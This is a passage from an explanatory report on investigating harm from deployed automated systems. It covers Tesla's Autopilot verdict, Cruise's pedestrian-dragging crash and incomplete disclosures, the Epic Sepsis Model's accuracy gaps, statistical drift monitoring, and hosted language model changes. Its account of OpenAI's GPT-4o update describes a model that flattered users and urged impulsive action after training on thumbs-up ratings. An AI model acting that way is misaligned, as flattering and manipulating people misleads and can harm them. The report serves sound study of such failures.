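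A design can be defective even if every car does what its engineers intended. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Foreseeable misuse counts in both tests, so a maker cannot always defend itself by showing that the driver ignored the manual.

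The plaintiffs said that the design was defective in three ways:

- **It let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.** They argued that General Motors already blocked its Super Cruise system outside its intended roads. The NTSB had recommended limits of this kind to six carmakers in 2017, and Tesla did not respond.
- **It monitored drivers poorly.** Tesla checked for hands on the steering wheel and did not use a camera to see where the driver was looking. In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash.
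- **It did not warn or brake for the Tahoe.** Tesla replied that it had designed these features for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and not for the side of a parked one.

Whether the car departed from expected behaviour matters most for the braking. If Tesla was right, the car behaved as designed when it failed to brake. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the car had malfunctioned, because it detected the obstacles but did not respond as the manual described. She could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed on its own or Autopilot had suppressed it, because the systems depended on each other in ways that were hard to see from outside.

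The jury did not need to settle this, because it could find Tesla liable for where it let people use Autopilot and how weakly it checked their attention, even if all the software worked. On that theory, the risk envelope itself was deficient. The jurors did not state in their verdict which theory they had accepted. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers that they accepted the arguments about the roads and the driver monitoring, which is plausible but uncertain.

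Tesla had also given two inconsistent public accounts of what the car could do. It told drivers in the manual never to rely on Autosteer to choose a path, but in 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and the car would start to brake, even if the cameras could not recognise the object. Judge Bloom allowed general statements about Autopilot as evidence of what an ordinary consumer might expect. Tesla objected that McGee had never heard them and that many described future cars. Whether McGee heard them matters less under a test based on what ordinary consumers expect, though it does bear on what caused this crash.

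Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been reaching for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without using it. But Florida law requires only that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial cause, and it allows for more than one such cause. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. His repeated lockouts, which Tesla had recorded, also suggest that he had learned to rely on the system.

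Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, especially with the driver's foot on the accelerator. This is a strong reply to the claim about braking. It is a less convincing reply to the claim about which roads the system could be used on, because a competitor was already restricting its own system. Tesla also said that no other car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, but that leaves open whether its car should have had one of them.

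### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued their losses at about $129 million in total. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million. It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders, because in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault could not have recovered anything from Tesla.

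The missing data may have increased the award. The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". Judge Bloom decided during the trial that the issue had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs use the argument on liability and refused Tesla's request for a corrective instruction. Cummings later told the press that she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not in the jury room, and Koopman and Nelson put more weight on Tesla's marketing and the design of the system. Tesla has a fair complaint if jurors punished it for a deception that the judge had not found.

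Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending there in July 2026. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups argue that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more. They also warn that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and might be hit from behind. The appeal could change the size of the award and the law on when a working system is defective.

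### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both developed and deployed its cars, and the one that crashed on 2 October 2023 had no operator inside. That night in central San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

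The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again because its software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a minor collision. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the car. Both firms reported in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

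As in Tempe, the software followed its rules after misreading the situation. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous when someone may be under the wheels. Anyone doing a competent hazard analysis would have asked how certain the software had to be before moving the car again.

Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew. The company was preoccupied with correcting reports that its car had caused the accident, and it showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, learned of the later movement from another agency,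 and received the full video on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise had commissioned the report, so this finding needed independent confirmation. Federal prosecutors later charged the company with providing a false record to influence an investigation, and Cruise admitted responsibility in a settlement.

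| Date | Who acted | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe driving and misleading information |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled the software in 950 cars | The car's response after a collision |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | Incomplete disclosure |
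| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution | A false report |

All the fines were for what Cruise had told officials, not for how its car drove. One reason is that an omission is much easier to prove, because an official can compare a written report with the video. Penalising the driving would have required a legal standard for how a driverless car should behave after a collision, and no federal standard existed. Separate penalties for withholding information also remove an incentive to stay silent, since a company that risked punishment only for the crash could gain by hiding evidence of what its car had done.

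Cruise had preserved its data, but officials depended on Cruise staff to play the video for them. They needed their own copy on the first day, before they relied on anyone's description of the video.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise had to file its federal reports under a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2021, two years after the Key Largo crash. The order covers driverless systems and Level 2 driver assistance, and applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash just because the system switched itself off shortly before impact, as Autopilot did in McGee's car.

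The agency relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash after learning of it, up from one. Serious crashes include ones where someone dies or needs hospital treatment, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

Companies have only five days to submit a written account, but crash data can be at risk much sooner. McGee's car marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion within minutes. On the reporting form, companies indicate what kinds of data exist, such as video or remote readings, but they do not have to attach the data. If the Key Largo crash happened today, Tesla would have to report it, but the snapshot could still remain unnoticed on its servers until someone demanded it.

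## A hospital sepsis model: testing whether error rates have left their stated range

In each of the car cases, investigators reconstructed a single event. A hospital prediction model scores every patient many times a day. As with the imagined skin-cancer detector, one missed case does not show that the model has departed from its stated error rate, so an investigator has to count errors across many patients and work out whether chance could explain the total.

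The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented case in which a hospital's count differed from the developer's figure. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can cause organ failure. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. The developer, Epic Systems, released the model in 2018 and sells medical-records software to more than half of the country's hospitals and health systems. The model calculates a new risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. The hospital, as deployer, chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

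### Epic's figure and the hospital's figure

Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

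In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. They took the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, leaving out those that came after a clinician had intervened, and determined for themselves which patients had developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

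Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Staff had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients the model caught. An alert might have helped the other 183, who made up 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

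Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model for its own staff. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients in real use. The point about thresholds fairly addresses the complaint about false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients at a higher threshold. The choice of threshold also does not explain the low AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds.

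The model had probably not deviated from its baseline. Singh traced the gap to two decisions Epic made during development. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Hospitals wanted a warning before their own staff suspected sepsis, and Epic's baseline was a poor measure of that.

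A single patient's death could not have revealed the gap between the two figures, because a model with an AUC of 0.83 also misses patients. The evidence was in thousands of stored scores and outcomes. The hospital held both, so it could compare them without Epic's cooperation, whereas the families in the Tesla case had to go to court.

### What a stated accuracy has to specify

Later studies show how much the result depends on how researchers measure it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The model ranked patients well when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, but little better than chance when they counted only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on tests and treatments that clinicians had ordered because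 they already suspected sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time the outside researchers' results broadly agreed with Epic's own figure, which was 0.83 to 0.86. Even so, at thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds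 ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Two further studies ran the second version without showing its scores to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three official definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 encounters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of evaluating the model on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual way uses only each patient's highest score, and for patients with sepsis it includes only the hours just before onset, which nobody could have identified at the time. The stricter way measures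 the model's performance at every hour, as staff would experience it.

| Version and study | What the researchers counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First, University of Michigan | Scores from the whole stay | 0.87 |
| | Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| | Scores before a blood culture was ordered | 0.53 |
| Second, Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as Medicare defines it for hospital quality reports | 0.94 |
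| | Sepsis as most clinical researchers define it | 0.89 |
| | Sepsis as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define it | 0.85 |
| Second, Tuttle and colleagues | Highest score for each stay | 0.86 |
| | Scores at every hour | 0.62 |

By the hourly measure, Tuttle and colleagues found about 24 false alerts for every true one. They used Epic's general version without retraining it on local patients, which probably made the model look worse.

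A developer who states an AUC of 0.85 without defining the illness, the time limit and the unit of counting has not given an investigator a usable baseline. If a hospital later measures 0.62, the model may have become worse or the hospital may have counted differently.

### Telling a raised error rate from chance

Suppose a developer states that a model will be wrong in no more than 5 per cent of cases, and a hospital finds that it is wrong in 7 per cent of the cases it checks. The strength of the evidence that the model's error rate exceeds the stated limit depends on how many cases the hospital checked.

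| | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 7 | 70 |
| Errors expected at a true rate of 5% | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of at least this many errors at a true rate of 5% | 23% | 0.35% |
| Range of true rates consistent with the result (95% confidence interval) | 3.4% to 13.7% | 5.6% to 8.8% |

If the model's true error rate is exactly at its stated limit of 5 per cent, a hospital that checks 100 cases will still find seven or more errors almost a quarter of the time, so that result should prompt it to check more cases. If it checks 1,000 cases, it will find 70 or more errors only about one time in 290. Finding that many would be strong evidence that the true rate is above 5 per cent, although it may be only slightly above.

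These figures assume that the cases are independent. Epic's model produces almost a hundred scores a day for each patient, and if one is wrong, the next probably is too. Counting each score as a separate case would greatly overstate the evidence, so it is safer to count patients or hospital stays.

The figures also assume that the hospital tests the data only once. Suppose it tests each month's new cases and raises an alarm whenever the result would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring at a true error rate of 5 per cent. If the true rate stays at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. If each test instead pools all the cases to date, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows as tests are repeated. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and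 Ramdas (2021) simulated repeating a standard test as data arrived. The test was designed to limit the false alarm rate to 10 per cent, but the rate soon exceeded that limit.

The hospital could divide its 5 per cent allowance for false alarms among the twelve checks, leaving about 0.4 per cent for each. It would then need much stronger evidence in any one month and would be slower to notice a real problem. An investigator who searches old records after a death also risks a false alarm from making many comparisons, because in a year of normal performance one month or one ward will often look bad.

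### A test that allows constant checking

A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid however often anyone looks at it. The simplest version uses a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the results are if the true error rate is 7 per cent than if it is 5 per cent. The ratio starts at 1. Every error multiplies it by 0.07 ÷ 0.05, which is 1.4, and every correct result multiplies it by 0.93 ÷ 0.95, which is about 0.979. After *k* errors in *n* cases, it equals

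(0.07 ÷ 0.05)^*k* × (0.93 ÷ 0.95)^(*n* − *k*)

With 7 errors in 100 cases, the ratio is about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. With 70 errors in 1,000 cases, it is about 43, which is more than enough if the hospital has decided to raise an alarm at 20. At a steady error rate of 7 per cent, the ratio would pass 20 after about 800 cases.

An alarm level of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 in 20, even if the hospital checks after every patient. When the true rate is 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979, which is 1. The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, stopping there would give them more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. If the true rate is lower than 5 per cent, the game is unfavourable and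 false alarms are even less likely.

This guarantee holds only if the investigator chooses the 7 per cent in advance. An investigator who picks it afterwards, because it was the observed rate, has chosen the alternative that makes the ratio as large as possible. Specifying 10 per cent beforehand would have given a ratio of about 0.17 from the same 1,000 cases, since 70 errors fit a rate of 5 per cent better than 10. If the true rate is 5.5 per cent, the ratio for 7 against 5 tends to shrink, and the hospital may never get an alarm even though the model has exceeded its limit.

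Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that does not require a specific alternative. It also allows for the fact that the developer's own figure is an estimate. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer measures the error rate on a set of cases with known outcomes and calculates an upper bound on the true rate.
2. Someone chooses a tolerance, which is the increase in errors that would be too small to matter.
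3. As outcomes arrive after deployment, the monitor calculates a lower bound on the model's average error rate in use. This bound is wider than an ordinary confidence limit, so that it remains valid under constant checking.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the lower bound in use rises above the earlier upper bound plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chance that the first bound is wrong plus the chance that the second is. The test requires no assumption about how the patients have changed, and a change in patients that leaves accuracy intact should not trigger it. This is useful because people are bad at judging which changes will harm accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained to read handwritten digits coped with some distortions that looked serious but failed when the digits were simply moved within the image.

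The tolerance is a decision about what is acceptable, so it belongs in the risk envelope. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and used 1,000 initial cases, which put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With the same margins, a model with a measured error rate of 5 per cent would trigger an alarm only when the lower bound passed 12.5 per cent. A true rate of 7 per cent should never trigger one, no matter how many patients it affected. If the developer has promised a fixed ceiling, the hospital can compare the lower bound with that ceiling instead.

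Because the test uses an average over the whole period since deployment, a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a model makes 5 per cent errors for a year and then 10 per cent for three months, with the same number of patients each month, its average is still only 6 per cent. Methods that estimate when the error rate changed handle this better, and the estimated date helps an investigator find out what else happened then. Even these methods are slow to detect small changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay grows as the rise in errors gets smaller.

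A positive result from any of these tests is about the model's error rate across patients. Estimating the chance that the higher rate caused one person's harm requires a separate calculation.

### Monitoring without outcomes

All of these tests need the true outcomes, or labels. A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but for models that predict cancer or loan defaults, the outcomes may not be known for years. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test remains valid when labels arrive late, but the alarm comes later, and people continue to rely on the model in the meantime. Several groups have therefore tried to detect a rise in errors before the outcomes are known.

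In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They use old cases with known outcomes to find a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, then count how many new cases fall above it. In tests on four datasets with artificial changes, this method detected 83 per cent of the harmful changes, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of the alarms were false.

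The results were weaker on real changes. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from 2014 census data for individual American states, then tested them on other states and later years. The method detected 48 per cent of the harmful changes, although very few of its alarms were false. Its guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases above the cut-off whose errors are in fact small does not rise after deployment. The researchers found only slight violations in their experiments, but a hospital without outcome data cannot check the assumption for its own patients.

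In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead measure disagreement between models. They generate many slightly different versions of a model that all fit the original data, and measure how often these versions contradict the main model on patients like those in that data. The monitor raises an alarm if the versions contradict it unusually often on new patients. They tested this on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days, and report few alarms when accuracy had not fallen.

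Neither approach can detect every kind of failure. Suppose a new infection makes patients seriously ill while their temperatures and blood pressures stay normal. The records would look the same as before and the versions of the model would still agree, so only the patients' outcomes could show that all the versions were wrong.

A compromise is to obtain a few true outcomes and estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels. The method compares these predictions with the true labels on the small set of cases that have both, and subtracts the average bias. This correction preserves Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee however poor the predictions are, although better predictions lead to faster alarms.

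Adding unlabelled cases made detection only modestly faster. Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised one. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only method did so at about step 530. The experiments allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 25 per cent, and a hospital that wanted 5 per cent would have to wait longer for an alarm.

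In an inquiry after harm, an alarm raised without outcome labels is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to collect outcomes. A hospital would be in a much better position if its clinicians regularly reviewed a small random sample of cases, which would take far less work than reviewing every case.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A more serious problem arises when staff act on a prediction and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of those 200 would develop sepsis without extra treatment. Another 50 patients develop it without an alert. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of the 100 cases.

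| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 200 patients with alerts | 100 | 60 |
| Sepsis among the 800 patients without alerts | 50 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 50% | 30% |
| Share of sepsis cases that the model caught | 67% | 55% |

The model performs equally well in both columns, but in the second, 40 successes look like false alarms. The model therefore appears worse when staff respond better. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was wrong by about 65 per cent of its true value. A hospital that trusted the recorded figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

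One remedy is to hide the scores for a random group of patients and measure accuracy only on them. This keeps staff responses to the alerts from affecting the measurement, but it may put those patients at risk once staff depend on the alerts. A silent trial before launch avoids that risk but cannot detect later changes.

Ansari and colleagues propose instead estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, the model's use reduced sepsis from 15 per cent of patients to 11 per cent, a drop of 4 percentage points. Alerts went to 20 per cent of patients, so the correction adds 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20 percentage points, to the recorded 30 per cent and recovers the true figure of 50 per cent. The correction requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can rule out an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients. The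 method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model like Epic's, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

The figure for sepsis among patients without alerts needs no correction. It is the same in both columns of the table because no alert prompted staff to act. If staff see only the alerts, a hospital can monitor these missed cases directly. They are also the cases most likely to be the subject of a complaint.

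*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng et al., 2022) describes the same problem in another sepsis system, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Once the patient receives additional treatment, nobody can observe whether that estimate was right. Feng and colleagues developed a test for changes in such models, but Ansari and colleagues point out that the test becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the distortion is greatest.

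Good accuracy after deployment can be equally misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy improves. An investigator who looked only at accuracy would miss this harm, and would have to compare what happened to patients before and after the hospital began using the model to find it.

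Alerts can also distort the record of who had sepsis. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as septic only after staff have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt those steps and so help its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the second version went live, which suggests the effect was small in their study. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison cannot show how those alerts had already affected the records.

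### Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

Once an investigator has good evidence that accuracy has fallen, they need to find out why. Distribution shift may be the reason even if the software is unchanged. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) lists many sources of shift, including patients' ages, the treatments available and how staff measure and record information. Differences between hospitals matter too. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the first version of Epic's model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

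Several of these may change at once. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) propose a way to divide the total fall in performance among them. They first estimate how the model would have performed if only one thing had changed. For a change in patients, for example, they give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new patients. They repeat this for every combination of changes. They then calculate each change's *Shapley value*, which is its share of the fall under a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

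Suppose that a model's error rate has risen from 5 to 7 per cent since a hospital began to admit older patients and changed how nurses record vital signs. The reweighted data suggest that the older patients alone would have added 0.4 percentage points and the new recording practice alone 1.0, but together they added 2.0. The share of each depends on which change comes first:

| Order of changes | Added by older patients | Added by recording practice |
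|---|---|---|
| Patients first | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Recording first | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The averages add up to the full 2 points. A third possible cause is a change in the outcomes, such as an infection that makes patients with mild signs more likely to develop sepsis. Three causes can be ordered in six ways, and the calculation averages over all of them.

Reweighting works only if the old data include patients like the new ones. A hospital that opens its first cancer ward may have no earlier cancer patients to reweight. The shares describe a fall in accuracy and do not measure fault. Nobody is to blame for an ageing population, but a hospital that changed its recording practice without rechecking the model would need to explain why.

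### Device reports and approved plans for change

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices, including many that use machine learning, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. A manufacturer must report, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may also send reports.

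These reports can alert the agency to a hazard nobody had listed, especially if several hospitals describe the same fault. They can also help establish when a manufacturer first learned of a problem, which is important in deciding who should have acted.

Reports in the database cannot establish an error rate, because the database does not record how often hospitals used each device and many events never reach it. Ten reports could come from a thousand uses or from ten million. A report also does not prove that the device caused the harm.

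This reporting system works poorly for prediction software because the software's most important failures are hard to see. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops, but if a sepsis model gives no alert, staff see what looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan only by comparing the model's scores with patient outcomes, and clinicians seem unlikely to have reported them one at a time. Some hospital software is outside the system because Congress decided in 2016 that certain kinds of decision support for clinicians are not medical devices.

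A more promising source for an investigator is the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress added to device law in December 2022. Manufacturers normally need new permission from the FDA before making a significant change to a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

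This gives an investigator a dated baseline that the company cannot rewrite after an accident. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a sepsis model on each hospital's patients, provided the new version catches at least 80 per cent of cases in a specified test. After a death, the investigator can check which version was running, whether the plan covered that change and whether the version passed. If it caught only 74 per cent and the manufacturer released it anyway, the investigator could establish the departure from the test record, without waiting for data on a thousand patients.

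The plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If the patients change but the software does not, a model can become much less accurate without breaching the plan, unless the manufacturer has also promised to monitor it in use. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 overview for clinicians, reports that hospitals and vendors never systematically re-evaluate most clinical AI tools after deployment. It also cites an analysis finding that the FDA cleared most AI devices on the basis of past data from a single site. If a plan's tests use data from only one site, an updated model can pass them all and still perform poorly at another hospital.

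## Hosted language models: detecting a change that users cannot see

An approved plan for changes lets an investigator look up which version of a medical device was running when a patient came to harm. Customers of a hosted language model rarely have such a plan. The model runs on the provider's computers, and customers reach it through a chatbot or an API, which lets their own software send requests. The provider can retrain the model, compress it to save money, move it to other hardware or rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, all without changing the product's name. After a harmful answer, an investigator therefore has to establish what was running that day before comparing it with any baseline.

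OpenAI and Anthropic have both published post-mortems of changes that made their models worse. These are the companies' own accounts, but they contain details that outsiders could not have discovered.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to replace the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

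OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to changes in training. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

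Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

- **Offline tests**, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** had spent time talking to it. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.

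OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, which OpenAI had just used to train the model.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so by the company's own account, the model departed from a published baseline. But OpenAI had not turned this guidance into a test that could block a release.

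OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. By then the model's flattery was public knowledge. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, called it "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

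| Date in April 2025 | What a ChatGPT user who chose GPT-4o was talking to |
|---|---|
| Before the 24th | The earlier version |
| 24th to 25th | Either version, as the update spread |
| 25th to late on the 27th | The new version |
| Late on the 27th to the 28th | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| 28th to 29th | Either version, as the rollback spread |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

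Users saw the same name, GPT-4o, all week. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and its release notes gave little detail. In a lawsuit over a GPT-4o conversation, the date alone might not be enough to establish which version produced the answers.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, people complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic had not retrained or replaced any of the models.

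| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| A wrong setting put stray characters in answers, such as Thai words in English text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure | 2 September |
| A bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure | 4 September |

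The first fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The average share of misrouted requests is a poor guide to what any one customer experienced, because routing was "sticky" and someone whose first request went to the wrong server would probably return to it with the next. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, less than 0.0004 per cent of requests were misrouted.

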